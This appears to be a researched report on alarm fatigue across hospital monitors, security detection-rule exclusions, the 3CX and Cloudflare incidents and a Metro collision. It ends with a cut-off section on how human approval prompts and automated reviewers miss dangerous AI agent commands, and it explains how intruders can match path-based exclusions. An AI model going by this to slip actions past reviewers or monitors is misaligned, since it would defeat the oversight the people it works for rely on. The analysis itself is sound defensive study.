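Individual cases vary in how clearly they involve alarm fatigue. Bråberg and colleagues cite deaths that occurred after nurses failed to respond to alarms for a low heart rate, and the original source attributed these deaths to alarm fatigue. In another case, a patient died from a lack of oxygen that nobody noticed because the monitoring equipment was off. Fatigue could explain that death only if it was why someone had switched the equipment off.

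Surveys suggest that alarm-related harm extends beyond a few famous cases. In *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units*, 17 of 92 nurses and nursing technicians from Brazilian ICUs had experienced an adverse event related to an alarm. Some may have remembered the same event, so 17 isn't a count of affected patients, and the events weren't necessarily fatal.

After the reported deaths, the Joint Commission required hospitals to make alarm safety a priority by July 2014. Sowan and colleagues' 2015 survey covered a heart and transplant ICU working towards this requirement. The unit had no policy on managing alarms. All but one of its 39 nurses agreed that nuisance alarms cause caregivers to turn alarms off when they shouldn't, compared with 78% of respondents in a 2011 national survey. Only about half of the unit's nurses thought that colleagues recognised lethal alarms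 quickly and acted on them immediately. The unit had installed new monitors two and a half months before the survey, but just one nurse thought newer monitors had solved most of the old problems.

People admit to less when asked about their own behaviour. Lewandowska, Mędrzycka-Dąbrowska and colleagues (2023) surveyed 400 Polish nurses for *Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units*, and 9.5% said they usually or always turned alarms down at the start of a shift. The question is narrower than the American one and was asked in a different country, so the two figures do not conflict. Even 9.5% would be a serious problem if those nurses made the alarms too quiet to hear.

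### Fewer alarms and uncertain benefits

Hospitals can sharply reduce alarms by widening the limits that trigger them and adding delays. *Alarm Management*, from the American hospital system Dartmouth-Hitchcock, compares settings designed to catch serious deterioration with those typical of critical care. Raising the upper limit for pulse rate from 120 to 140 beats a minute reduced alarms by 93%, and dropping the lower limit from 60 to 50 reduced them by 95%. A 15-second delay then removed about 80% of the remaining alarms. With all the changes, patients had 4.2 alarms per day of monitoring, compared with 83.0 under critical-care settings. The total time each nurse spent within earshot of alarms fell from 1.2 hours per shift to 3.6 minutes.

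Other interventions have had smaller or more variable effects. Fernandes and colleagues cite reviews in which alarm delays cut false alarms by 25% to 67% and various measures cut all alarms by 18.5% to 89%. Johansson and colleagues cite reductions of 9% to 50% in heart-monitor alarms after staff adjusted the limits and prepared patients' skin properly before attaching electrodes. Better electrode contact reduces detector errors without hiding anything about the patient. Wider limits, by contrast, stop the monitor from reporting some readings it used to report. Chambrin and colleagues noted that wider limits reduce false alarms but increase missed events.

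A drop in alarms is weak evidence of greater safety, as it is when integrity alarms are silenced, so a hospital also has to check what happened to its patients.

A project at a children's hospital by Pater and colleagues reduced initial alarm notifications from 71 to 22 per monitored bed per day, according to Philips' *Time series evaluation of improvement interventions to reduce alarm notifications* (2026). Calls to the medical emergency team and transfers to intensive care did not change. Nurses were more satisfied, and their responses became faster and more appropriate. Philips sells patient monitors, so it has an interest in publicising such results, but Pater and colleagues published the study in a medical journal in 2020.

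The unchanged emergency figures suggest that removing two thirds of the notifications did no obvious harm, but they don't show that it prevented any. Emergencies are uncommon on most wards, so a project at one hospital could easily miss a modest change in either direction. If the main purpose is to give nurses more time and quiet, the project still succeeded.

Training has mixed results. One team observed 60 ICU nurses in Iran for 100 hours before and 100 hours after a four-hour workshop and the introduction of an alarm manual. Their paper, *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, reports that the share of effective responses rose from 38.9% to 46.9%. More than half were still not effective, and the before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. In the Polish survey, nurses trained on their monitors reported less alarm fatigue, but all the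 factors in the statistical model explained no more than 6% of the differences between nurses.

Reducing alarms may not make nurses feel less fatigued either. Lewandowska and colleagues cite a project by Seifert and colleagues in which the number of alarms fell but the nurses' fatigue did not. They also cite two training projects after which nurses reported less fatigue or anxiety. Nurses' answers to a questionnaire may depend on staffing, long shifts and other stresses that have little to do with alarms. A hospital that relied on such questionnaires could miss an improvement in how staff respond to alarms, or conclude that responses had improved when they hadn't.

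Fernandes and colleagues propose leaving every alarm on and attaching an estimate of how likely it is to be false. Their program bases this estimate on four equally weighted factors: whether a sensor's battery may be low, how long ago staff changed the electrodes and prepared the skin, whether the patient has left the bed, and whether the patient has changed position. A nurse would still receive an alarm after a patient turned over, but with a label suggesting a harmless cause.

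This avoids hiding a real emergency, but it depends on up-to-date information about routine care. Staff would have to enter four of the program's eight inputs by hand, including the last time anyone changed a battery or an electrode. If a busy nurse forgot to enter an electrode change, the next estimate would be less accurate. Fernandes and colleagues tested the program on a simulated ICU with four patients, so they could confirm that it produced labels but could not tell whether nurses would make better decisions with them. A label that is usually right could also lead nurses not to check on a patient in the rare case when the patient turns over and deteriorates at the same time.

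## How do security teams silence noisy alarms, and do they ever restore them?

Security teams silence a noisy alarm either by switching off the rule that produces it or by adding an exclusion, a condition under which the rule no longer fires. Pressing the silence key on a hospital monitor mutes the alarm for two minutes, but an exclusion usually has no end date. In one large public collection of rules, maintainers added exclusions about five times as often as they withdrew them, and about 87% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Many of these may still make sense, because the harmless activity that prompted them may have continued.

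### Tuning rules to the workload

Before their interviews with security analysts, Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 people who worked in SOCs. Fourteen agreed that their tools often reported security events that had not happened, and two disagreed. Five agreed that the tools often missed real events, and six disagreed. Respondents' counts varied widely. One said that 1 in 100 of the alarms they investigated was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200. The 99% in the study's title was also one analyst's estimate.

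Some benign triggers puzzled analysts because nobody had told them about a change. One analyst's team noticed a flood of unusual network traffic and asked the networking staff, who sat next to them but didn't know what it was. The traffic came from a newly installed security tool. In the survey, 15 of the 20 respondents agreed that keeping up with changes to a network was difficult but necessary for diagnosing an alarm.

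Analysts reduce the noise by tuning, which means reviewing a rule's past alarms and adjusting the rule. A manager at one SOC described reviewing past alarms with customers to find out which they could do without. But some noisy rules have to stay. The SOC whose customer sold "drop tables" could not switch off the rule that fired at every sale, because it also detected attacks on databases.

Alahmadi and colleagues recruited participants through their own contacts, mostly in Britain, and caution against generalising from the results. But in *Alert Alchemy* (2023), Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues also found that false alarms cause much of the work for people who write and edit the rules. They interviewed 17 professionals at nine organisations about rules that detect attacks in network traffic. Seven of the 17 worked for the same company.

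All 17 participants judged a rule partly by how many alarms it produced, and 16 by how many of those were false. Only three named missed attacks as a main concern, while most participants considered a flood of alarms the worst failure that could happen in their work. Everyone in a SOC notices a flood, but a missed attack may never be discovered. At one company, a supplier introduced a rule that fired whenever a computer used SMB1, an outdated and insecure method of sharing files. Many businesses still used SMB1 legitimately, and one participant said the rule "broke everything".

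Many SOCs buy rules from suppliers, sometimes tens of thousands at a time. If one of these rules is too noisy, the SOC tends to switch it off instead of editing it, because the supplier's next update would undo the edit. Switching it off may greatly reduce the noise, because a few rules often cause most of it, but it also stops the alarms for any real attacks the rule would have caught. In *Ruling the Unruly*, Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues (2025) analysed about 30 million alarms from two customers of a commercial SOC over 390 days. A minority of the rules produced most of the alarms, and the vast majority never fired. The customers had 42 confirmed incidents, or about one for every 700,000 alarms. The SOC had already suppressed some rules because it judged that their false alarms outweighed their value.

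Vermeer and colleagues found that rule writers mostly heard back from analysts after a flood of alerts, and that organisations had almost no process for learning from missed attacks. Six participants wanted better records about their rules, such as a history of changes. Without one, a team may not know why a colleague silenced a rule, which makes it hard to judge whether restoring it is safe. The interviews do not show how often teams restore silenced alarms. Measuring that requires a record of every change, and few organisations let outsiders see their rules.

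### How an exclusion works

In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and U (2026) found such a record in Sigma, a public repository of detection rules written by practitioners from many organisations. Each rule describes a suspicious kind of entry in a computer's logs. Users convert the rules into the query language of their monitoring software.

One Sigma rule raises an alarm when someone deletes or disables certain scheduled tasks, which are jobs that Windows runs automatically. They include tasks for System Restore, for BitLocker and for Microsoft's antivirus program, Defender. An intruder might remove them to weaken a computer's protection, but upgrades of Defender also remove its tasks and then add them again. Each upgrade therefore set off the alarm. On 9 December 2022 a maintainer added a filter that matches any account whose name ends in a dollar sign, which marks the account as belonging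 to a machine instead of a person. The maintainer then changed the rule's final line from

condition: selection

to

condition: selection and not filter

Here "selection" is the original, unchanged description of the suspicious events. The rule now fires on those events only if the account responsible does not match the filter.

This exclusion covers much more than Defender upgrades because it applies to all seven task names in the rule. An intruder acting through a machine account could therefore delete the System Restore task without setting off this alarm. A comment in the rule gives the maintainer's reason, but neither the rule nor the repository includes guidance on when to reconsider the exclusion.

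Maintainers can also extend an existing exclusion. Another Sigma rule detects programs that access the memory of LSASS, a Windows process from which intruders often steal passwords. In November 2021 a maintainer added taskhostw.exe, a standard Windows program, to the rule's list of programs to ignore, and changed nothing else in the file.

Like Sigma, the rule collection published by Splunk, which makes monitoring software, contains exclusions for routine maintenance. One of its rules detects Windows system processes that start PowerShell, a command-line tool that intruders often use. After about two and a half years without changes to the rule's logic, a maintainer excluded activity involving the folder of a program that companies use to install software, because routine installations kept setting off the alarm. Long and Evans (2026), in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public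 Repositories*, report that maintainers rewrote much of the rule almost two years later, and the new version still contained the exclusion. An allow-rule similarly lets an AI agent run certain commands without an approval prompt.

### Exclusions added and withdrawn in Sigma

Dhananjeyan and U examined Sigma's history from December 2016 to April 2026, using data that Long and Evans had prepared. Maintainers had changed the detection logic of 2,355 rules at least once, in 8,234 revisions. Sigma has no label for a revision that silences an alarm, so Dhananjeyan and U wrote a test to find them. It compares three counts before and after each revision:

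- E, the number of separate conditions in the rule's exclusions
- V, the number of values listed in those conditions, such as program names
- S, the number of conditions that describe what the rule looks for

A revision counts as a suppression if S doesn't rise and either E rises or E stays the same and V rises. The Defender filter raised E from zero to one, and adding taskhostw.exe raised V by one. The condition on S leaves out revisions that extend a rule to new events and add an exclusion only to make the extension usable. In a relaxation, the exclusions shrink instead, and S again doesn't rise.

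| Type of revision | Number |
|---|---|
| Suppression | 1,642 |
| Relaxation | 304 |
| Rule extended, with an exclusion to make the extension usable | 73 |
| Exclusions rewritten with no net change | 354 |
| No change to the exclusions | 5,861 |

Maintainers added exclusions 5.4 times as often as they withdrew them. In 503 of the suppressions, or 31%, they only added a value to an existing list. A comparison of the rules' logical structure would miss these changes, because lengthening a list doesn't alter that structure.

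The imbalance is even larger if we count rules instead of revisions. Maintainers changed the exclusions of only 559 rules, of which 481 ended the period with more exclusions than they started with, 37 with fewer and 41 with the same number. The average also rose from less than 0.1 net exclusions per rule in the early years to about 0.57 in 2026, so growth in the repository doesn't explain the increase in exclusions. Maintainers added many exclusions long after a rule's initial tuning. The median rule was 492 days old when it gained one.

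To check the test, Dhananjeyan compared its results with his own judgement on 120 revisions, without seeing the maintainers' explanations. He could not decide on 27. Of the rest, the test had labelled 58 as suppressions, and he agreed on 48 (83%). If that rate holds for all 1,642 revisions labelled as suppressions, about 1,360 are genuine. He also estimated that the test finds about 91% of all suppressions, but this figure is much less certain because it depends on small samples of the other types of revision.

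One person, who had helped design the test, made all these judgements, and he discussed 15 of the revisions with an AI model. A second person might have judged some cases differently, especially since so many were unclear. However, the maintainers' messages provide some independent support for his judgements. Phrases such as "false positive" or "noisy" appeared in 30.9% of the messages that could be matched to a suppression, compared with 15.6% for relaxations and 3.0% for other revisions.

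The test also has errors that understate the imbalance. If a maintainer replaces two named programs with the whole folder that contains them, the rule ignores more activity, but V falls and the test records a relaxation. Merely removing a duplicate spelling of a folder name also counts as a relaxation. The ratio of 5.4 is therefore more likely too low than too high, unless errors among the suppressions are much more common than the sample suggests.

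### How long exclusions stay in force

Dhananjeyan and U could follow 1,584 of the exclusions over time. By April 2026, maintainers had withdrawn 203, and 1,381 were still in force. Some of the remaining exclusions were recent, so the share still in force would not show how long exclusions usually last. Dhananjeyan and U therefore used the Kaplan-Meier method, which calculates the chance that an exclusion stays in force through each successive period, based on those still under observation, then multiplies the chances together.

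| Time since the exclusion was added | Estimated share still in force |
|---|---|
| One month | 96.6% |
| Six months | 93.3% |
| One year | 89.9% |
| Three years | 86.7% |

About half of the 203 withdrawals happened within six months and three quarters within a year. After two years, maintainers almost never withdrew an exclusion.

When calculating the three-year figure, Dhananjeyan and U left out 58 suppressions that had no usable duration, including any that maintainers reversed within a day. Even if maintainers had reversed all 58 immediately, the figure would fall only to about 84%.

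Second, the study treats an exclusion as withdrawn when E and V return to their earlier levels or below. If a maintainer withdraws a different exclusion from the same rule, the study can therefore count the wrong one as withdrawn, so Dhananjeyan and U conclude that the true persistence must be at least 86.7%. But the method can also miss withdrawals. If a maintainer adds exclusion A, then exclusion B, and later withdraws A, the rule still has one more exclusion than it had before A, so the study counts A as still in force. Rules that gain exclusions often gain several, so this may have happened more than a few times. The true figure could be higher or lower than 86.7%.

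Sigma's rules are labelled with techniques from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques that attackers use. An exclusion matters more when its rule is the only one covering a technique, because there may be no other Sigma rule to catch an attack that the exclusion hides. Dhananjeyan and U found no sign that maintainers reconsider such exclusions sooner. Maintainers had withdrawn 8 of 71 exclusions (11%) in rules that were the only cover for a technique, and 175 of 1,268 (14%) in other rules. Chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.49).

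With only eight withdrawals in the first group, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. It also measured cover in 2026, and maintainers may have added or removed other rules since the exclusion. An organisation that uses Sigma may also have other tools that detect the same technique. The result provides no evidence that maintainers review the riskiest exclusions first, but it doesn't prove that they ignore the risk.

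### Edits that maintainers reversed within days

Long and Evans had earlier reported that Sigma's maintainers took a median of 114.5 hours, or just under five days, to reverse a change. That median covers only changes that the very next revision reversed, and Long and Evans found 383 of these among the 8,234 revisions, in 216 rules. It leaves out exclusions that nobody ever withdrew, so it does not conflict with exclusions that last for years.

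Many of the quick reversals also had little to do with false alarms. Long and Evans examined a Splunk rule that had gone back and forth nine times. Its maintainers were trying to detect the same activity throughout, but they had switched between two names for the same piece of data, tried two ways of writing the same condition, and corrected a typo. Across the Splunk rules, the median reversal took 159.6 hours.

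Long and Evans also used an AI model, GPT-5, to classify the purpose of each change. In Sigma, 41% of changes expanded what a rule could detect and 30% reduced false alarms. Another 12% did some of both, and the purpose of the rest was unclear. About 30% of Sigma rules with changed logic had alternated between expansion and reducing false alarms. The median gap between two successive changes of the same kind was 32 days for reducing false alarms and 125 days for expansion. Long and Evans suggest that maintainers have to respond quickly to false alarms but add new detections at a slower, planned pace.

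Given these figures, Dhananjeyan and U's conclusion that detection rules narrow over time looks too strong. They measured the growth of exclusions, and most expansions leave a rule's exclusions unchanged. A rule can detect more kinds of attack than it did five years ago and also have more exclusions, and detecting new kinds of attack doesn't restore the alarms that those exclusions silenced.

### Why maintainers might leave an exclusion in place

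Dhananjeyan and U suggest that exclusions last because they remove the alarms that would have prompted someone to review them. Analysts usually reconsider a rule after it fires, but it no longer fires on activity that a maintainer has excluded. The rule still fires on other activity, so it appears to work normally.

Adding an exclusion is also easier than removing one. The person adding it has a noisy alarm in front of them and knows what caused it. To remove it later, someone has to find out why it was added, whether the cause still exists and whether anything else now depends on it.

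A separate study of Sigma fits this explanation. *Credible Threat Detection?* (Virkud, Wang and Bates, 2026) found that maintainers continually adjust rules to reduce false alarms, based on feedback from users. Users can complain about an alarm that wastes their time, but they are unlikely to report one they never received.

In one rule, an exclusion outlasted its intended use. The rule raises an alarm when a program loads a component that manages Windows backup copies, as ransomware often does before it encrypts a computer's files. Legitimate backup software also loads this component, and over time maintainers added 27 exclusions to the rule. In April 2026, 24 were still in force and the other three had only been respelled. In October 2022 a maintainer excluded every program in the "Program Files" folders, where Windows keeps most installed software. A comment asked users to replace this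 exclusion with ones for the specific backup programs on their own computers. Three and a half years later, the broad exclusion was still in the published rule, so anyone who installed the rule without editing it got the exclusion too.

In other cases, an exclusion may persist because it is still correct. Microsoft still upgrades Defender, so removing the exclusion for its scheduled tasks would probably bring the old alarms back. This could also explain the timing of withdrawals, if maintainers correct mistaken exclusions within the first year and leave the sound ones in place. It could even explain why exclusions last just as long in rules that are the only ones that detect a technique, since the harmless software keeps running however many other rules there are.

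The Sigma data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Dhananjeyan and U acknowledge that they can identify exclusions that are broad or old, but not ones that are wrong. To find the wrong ones, someone would have to run the rules on a working network and record what each exclusion silences. An exclusion that had matched nothing for a year would probably be safe to remove, while one that matched a Defender upgrade every month would still be preventing false alarms.

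The results may also not apply to the exclusions a SOC writes for itself. Sigma's maintainers respond to reports from many organisations and can't see when the last of them stops using a program. A SOC's staff might know that their company had retired its old backup software and could then withdraw the exclusion. But they may also be busier than Sigma's maintainers and keep poorer records, as some of the people Vermeer and colleagues interviewed did. No comparable study has followed exclusions inside a working SOC.

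SOCs inherit Sigma's exclusions when they install its rules, so an exclusion written for one company's software may apply on networks that have never run it. If a SOC deletes the exclusion from its own copy, the next update may restore it. Suppliers' updates similarly undid local edits for the teams that Vermeer and colleagues interviewed.

### Exclusions that an intruder can match

An old exclusion does little harm if an intruder can't use it. Dhananjeyan and U therefore examined the 5,336 file names and folder paths that maintainers had added to exclusions over the nine years. They found that an intruder whose program had only an ordinary user's privileges could match 64.1% of them by choosing the program's name or location.

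Most of them specify only a file name or the end of a path. For example, a rule might ignore any program whose path ends in "\Windows\System32\csrss.exe", the location of a genuine Windows program. An ordinary user cannot write to the real System32 folder, but can create folders called "Windows" and "System32" inside a personal folder and put a malicious csrss.exe there. The rule would ignore the malicious program because its path has the same ending.

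A further 33.0% of the values name a protected location, where an intruder would first need greater privileges to place a file. These values vary in how much they allow. Some match a single program, while others match everything in a folder, so Dhananjeyan and U also sorted the values by breadth:

| What an intruder needs | Value matches one file | Value matches a folder or broad pattern |
|---|---|---|
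| Ordinary user privileges | 50.5% | 12.3% |
| Greater privileges | 18.4% | 13.3% |

The remaining 5.5% fall outside these four groups. Dhananjeyan and U recommend starting any review with the 657 values (12.3%) that are both broad and open to an ordinary user. They would leave alone the 984 values that match one file in a protected place.

The 64.1% figure probably overstates how many exclusions an intruder could use, because it treats each value separately and some exclusions require several conditions at once. In the rule about backup copies, several excluded file names apply only if the program is also inside the Windows folder, which an ordinary user can't normally write to. To use an exclusion, an intruder must also already be running a program on the computer, and may set off alarms from other rules.

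Anyone can read Sigma's exclusions and plan around them. Dhananjeyan and U found no evidence that attackers have done so, but their study included no data on attacks. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Uetz and colleagues tried to evade widely used detection rules on a real company network and succeeded with nearly half of them. That experiment tested ways around the rules in general, so it doesn't show how many rules could be evaded because of exclusions.

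Maintainers can sometimes close such a gap without bringing back the false alarms. In one revision, a Sigma maintainer found five exclusions that specified only a file name, such as chrome.exe or firefox.exe, which any intruder could have used. The maintainer replaced three with full paths to the genuine programs and deleted the other two.

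## What happens when a real breach looks like a routine update?

People may dismiss the alarm, silence it with an exclusion, or never receive it because they had left alerts off to avoid the noise. Each of these happened in at least one of three well-documented cases: unauthorised certificates for a Cloudflare service, a malicious update to 3CX's phone app, and a train collision in Washington. The collision involved no attacker, but it followed routine maintenance on the equipment that failed. False alarms played some part in all three, though none shows that fewer false alarms would have prevented the harm.

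### Twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a public service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 that converts website names into numerical addresses. Millions of devices use it, and those that connect over encryption check its certificate first.

Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Fina said it had been testing its own systems and had entered the wrong address. Fina revoked five of the certificates within 33 minutes, but the other seven stayed in force for nine days to more than three months.

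Fina submitted the certificates to public Certificate Transparency logs, where Cloudflare could have found them. Cloudflare runs some of these logs and alerts its customers to new certificates for their domains, yet it did not notice the problem for 18 months. An outsider posted about it on the discussion site Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare received a report through its own channel for security flaws on each of the next two days, but its staff misjudged both. They replied within 34 minutes to a third report, sent to a public mailing list. Cloudflare declared an incident about 31 hours after the first report through its own channel.

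Cloudflare named three failures. Its monitoring did not raise alerts for certificates that covered an IP address instead of a domain name. Its filters were also not good enough, and it managed too many names and certificates for staff to review them all by hand. Finally, because the monitoring was so noisy, Cloudflare had not switched on alerts for all of its domains.

Cloudflare's monitoring did not cover numerical addresses, so it would have missed these certificates even if it had produced no false alarms. Adding that coverage might not have helped, though. The two failures that came from noise suggest that staff could easily have overlooked the new alerts among those for routine renewals. A simple filter might have picked them out, because Cloudflare's own certificate for the service came from a different authority, DigiCert, and the unauthorised ones named a fictional company called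 "TEST D.D."

Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. An attacker would have needed a certificate's private key, a victim whose device trusted Fina, and a way to intercept the victim's traffic. Microsoft included Fina in its list of trusted authorities, but Apple, Android, Chrome and Mozilla did not. Fina said the keys had stayed in its controlled environment and that it had destroyed them, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Cloudflare also acknowledged that it probably couldn't see an attacker who intercepted traffic on its way to 1.1.1.1, so its findings don't rule out an attack.

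Cloudflare called the discovery lucky. Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most programs that use services like 1.1.1.1 do not. If Fina had kept its test certificates out of the logs, outsiders would have had no record of them.

### A malicious update with a genuine signature

3CX makes software for business phone calls and says more than 600,000 companies use it. In March 2023 it distributed updates to its Windows and Mac apps that contained an attacker's code. The updates carried 3CX's genuine digital signature, which confirmed where they came from but not that they were safe. Elastic Security Labs' *Elastic users protected from SUDDENICON's supply chain attack* describes how the malicious code waited seven days after installation before it contacted the attackers' servers. It could then download a program that collected data from web browsers, including saved login details,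 according to the Irish government alert *3CX Supply Chain Compromise* (NCSC, 2023).

On 22 March, SentinelOne's security software began to flag the app. A customer asked on 3CX's forum whether anyone else was seeing this, and others were. Some were already adding exclusions, reasoning that a signed app from a trusted manufacturer was probably safe, according to Techdirt's *3CX Knew Its App Was Being Flagged By AV Platforms*. On 28 March, 3CX's support staff joined the discussion and told customers to contact SentinelOne. When one customer suggested that 3CX contact SentinelOne itself, they replied that there were too many antivirus companies to call.

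3CX had looked into the alarms, though. Its chief executive, Nick Galea, told The Register that the company had tested the app on VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus programs. The scan found nothing, so 3CX concluded that SentinelOne's alarm was a false positive. Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023) quotes Galea as saying, "It's not unusual for VoIP apps," which are apps that make calls over the internet. 3CX repeated the scan a few days later and got the same result.

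SentinelOne's software had flagged suspicious behaviour, such as injecting code into the memory of other programs. A file scan is a different test and can easily miss malicious code that antivirus companies have not seen before. The clean result was therefore weak evidence against the alarm, and a second scan of the same kind added little.

The security company CrowdStrike publicly reported the attack on 29 March. Galea then advised customers to uninstall the app. According to ITPro's *3CX CEO suggests state-sponsored hackers behind supply chain malware attack*, he said that 3CX had received a report of the problem that evening. But customers had been posting about the alarms for a week.

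The security company Fortinet says that many organisations added "poorly scoped" exclusions. One rule in Fortinet's own product fired when someone installed the app, because the app started listening for network connections. The clean and malicious versions both did this, so Fortinet considered it safe to exclude the app from that rule. Another rule fired when the attackers' final program loaded into memory and tried to connect to their servers. Customers who excluded the app from only the first rule would still have received the second alarm, unless they had excluded it from every rule. The seven-day wait gave customers time to add an exclusion before the more serious alarm was due.

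Some security products blocked the update automatically, and customers objected to that too. Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* describes angry customers whose call centres had stopped working. The company's researchers took almost a day to work out why their product had blocked a signed update, and some customers overrode the block. Palo Alto Networks has an interest in showing that the product it sells worked. But if its researchers needed almost a day to explain the alarm, a customer with less information could reasonably have found the alarm hard to judge.

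It is unclear how much harm the dismissed alarms caused. Huntress, another security company, sent its clients 2,783 reports of the malicious app, from about 8,000 computers that ran 3CX software, according to its *3cx voip software compromise supply chain threats*. It decided not to disconnect the affected computers automatically because this might have cut off clients' phones. 3CX said that the attackers seemed to choose their targets and that the malicious files stayed dormant on the vast majority of systems. None of these accounts includes the number of customers who added exclusions or a comparison of their losses with those of other customers.

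3CX has since changed how it handles such alarms. Its forum now has a *Security / Anti Virus Alerts* section, where staff pass customers' alarms on to the relevant security company.

### Track-circuit alarms before the Washington Metro collision

The Washington Metro divides its main tracks into about 3,000 sections, called track circuits. Equipment sends an electrical signal through the rails of each section to a receiver at the other end. A train's wheels divert the signal, so the control system treats a missing signal as a sign of a train and slows or stops any train behind it. Engineers chose this design so that a fault would normally make an empty section look occupied, which delays trains but does not put them at risk.

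Early on 17 June 2009, as part of a planned replacement programme, a crew replaced a part that feeds the signal into the rails near Fort Totten station. They had to raise the transmitter's power from 30% to 55% to make that section of track work with the new part. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the accident, found nothing wrong with the new part or the power setting. But according to the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), the older electronics produced a stray signal at that setting. The stray signal leaked through the equipment rack and was similar enough to the real one to activate the receiver, so the section looked empty even when a train was on it.

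For five days the control system lost track of almost every train that crossed the section. Each train coasted on to the next section, where the system detected it again. But on the afternoon of 22 June, a slow-moving train stopped entirely inside the faulty section. The system sent the train behind it a command to travel at 55 miles an hour. That train's driver applied the emergency brake, but too late. The collision killed nine people, including the driver, and ambulances took 52 others to hospital.

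Software in the control centre raised an alarm whenever a section seemed wrongly occupied or wrongly empty. Each week it raised about 5,000 alarms of the first kind and 3,000 of the second, or roughly 48 an hour in total. About 100 sections caused most of them. Because there were so many, the transit authority had classed them as minor, and the software deleted any that nobody had acknowledged within 60 seconds.

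The section near Fort Totten had contributed to this noise for 18 months. After a crew replaced the part at its other end in December 2007, the section began to flicker between occupied and empty when no train was present, though it still detected real trains. Maintenance staff opened a work order in February 2008 and closed it that September without recording what they had done, and the flickering continued. So when the dangerous fault began in June 2009, the section already had a long history of less dangerous alarms.

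The NTSB concluded that the volume of alarms "would have thoroughly desensitized" the controllers, and that nobody could have expected them to foresee the collision. It inferred this from the number of alarms and the system's design, without measuring how controllers responded. It also found that the authority had not made clear how controllers should respond to the alarms. Their displays were not designed to warn of collisions, so even a controller who studied every alarm might not have prevented the crash.

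Some people also knew about the fault without an alarm. The installation crew saw the section flickering, watched two trains pass and reported the flickering to the maintenance centre. The crew leader later said that the system had detected the first train, but the recorded data show that it had not. The maintenance centre opened a work order, but nobody acted on it before the collision. Managers did not see the work order because their review list included only problems with an "incident ticket", and this problem had none.

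A second crew tested the section that day or the next (the NTSB gives both dates). They also saw it flickering, but it passed their test and the flickering stopped, so they did not report it to the maintenance centre. They didn't know about the open work order. The installation crew's supervisor told investigators, "The mentality now is move trains." The authority gave priority to faults that held up trains and did not treat flickering as a safety problem.

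The authority already had two better ways to find the fault. In 2005 a similar failure had nearly caused two collisions near Rosslyn station, where one train stopped about 20 feet short of another. Engineers then instructed technicians to test the middle of each section as well as the end. None of the technicians interviewed after the 2009 collision knew about it. When investigators tested the middle of the Fort Totten section, it failed, so either crew could have found the fault with the same test.

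After the 2005 incidents, engineers also wrote a program that searched recorded data for trains that had disappeared. It looked for sections that became empty less than three seconds after the next one became occupied, because even a short train could not leave a section that quickly. The engineers recommended running it once a month, but the authority could find no records that anyone had done so. After the collision, engineers began running it twice a day.

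The NTSB's probable cause statement cites the faulty electronics and the authority's failure to adopt the 2005 test everywhere. It does not mention alarm fatigue, though it lists poor monitoring of the control system and the lack of a safety culture as contributing factors. The maintenance work created the conditions for the fault, and the volume of alarms made it harder to notice. But staff also had an open report about the section for five days.

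These alarms also differed from the benign triggers that authorised updates produce, because many came from real faults that the authority had come to tolerate. Repairing the 100 worst sections would have removed most of the alarms without hiding any faults.

### What such cases can prove

The remedy depends on whether people ignored an alarm, switched it off or never switched it on. People who ignore alarms may respond better if fewer are false. If an exclusion switched the alarm off, the exclusion has to be narrowed or withdrawn. If the monitor never covered the event, it needs wider coverage, which may produce more false alarms. All three problems appear in these cases, sometimes within the same organisation.

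| Alarm | What happened to it | Would fewer false alarms have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's alerts for numerical addresses | Never on, because the system did not cover them | Not without closing the gap |
| Cloudflare's alerts for some other domains | Never on, because of noise | Probably, but Cloudflare found no other unauthorised certificates |
| SentinelOne's alarms, at 3CX | Checked twice, then dismissed | Possibly, since 3CX considered such alarms normal |
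| Security alarms, at some 3CX customers | Switched off with exclusions | Possibly, but many customers also relied on the signature |
| Metro's track-circuit alarms | Deleted by the software after a minute | Possibly, if controllers had also had clear instructions |
| Metro's search for lost trains | No record that anyone ran it | Unknown |

Only some of these rows fit the usual idea of alarm fatigue. 3CX comes closest, because earlier false alarms seem to have made a weak check look sufficient. At Cloudflare and the Metro, noise mainly affected how people chose to set up the monitoring. Those choices can stop an alarm from reaching even a new employee who has never heard a false one.

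The 3CX attack is enough on its own to show that a valid signature does not make an alarm safe to dismiss. Detailed records can also show how a failure developed, as the Metro's data did when they contradicted the crew leader's memory of the first train. People's reasons are harder to check. Galea and Cloudflare both explained their decisions after the mistakes had become public, when they knew which facts mattered.

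Cases like these cannot show how often dismissing an alarm is a mistake, because people investigate and publish them only after something has gone wrong. In the week the 3CX attack became public, Microsoft Defender flagged many harmless links to the video-call service Zoom as malicious. Euro Security's *Backdoor in 3CX VoIP software* suggests that the number of alarms may have led security teams to ignore valid ones. Any team that dismissed the Zoom alarms was right, but people rarely investigate correct dismissals.

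Suppose companies dismiss 10,000 alarms about signed updates in a year, and one of those updates is malicious. The one mistake may lead to news coverage and a government alert, while the 9,999 correct dismissals leave almost no public record. Someone who read only the published cases would think that dismissing such alarms always ended badly, although it was correct 99.99% of the time. Even so, checking every alarm would be worthwhile if it reliably prevented an attack that cost more than 10,000 times as much as one check. To choose between the two policies, an organisation needs to estimate how many dismissed alarms were real, which it could do by fully investigating a random sample of them.

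## How well do people and automated reviewers catch dangerous actions by AI agents?

In a study with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped about one in seven dangerous commands from an AI agent, while an automated reviewer blocked about nine in ten of the same commands. The automated reviewer missed far more in independent tests where the danger depended on what the user meant or on code that the command would run.

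These studies are mostly about approval prompts, which ask a person to allow or refuse a single action by an agent before it runs. Researchers can measure how often people make mistakes by planting dangerous requests and counting how many get approved, which isn't possible with published breaches.

### One dangerous command per tester

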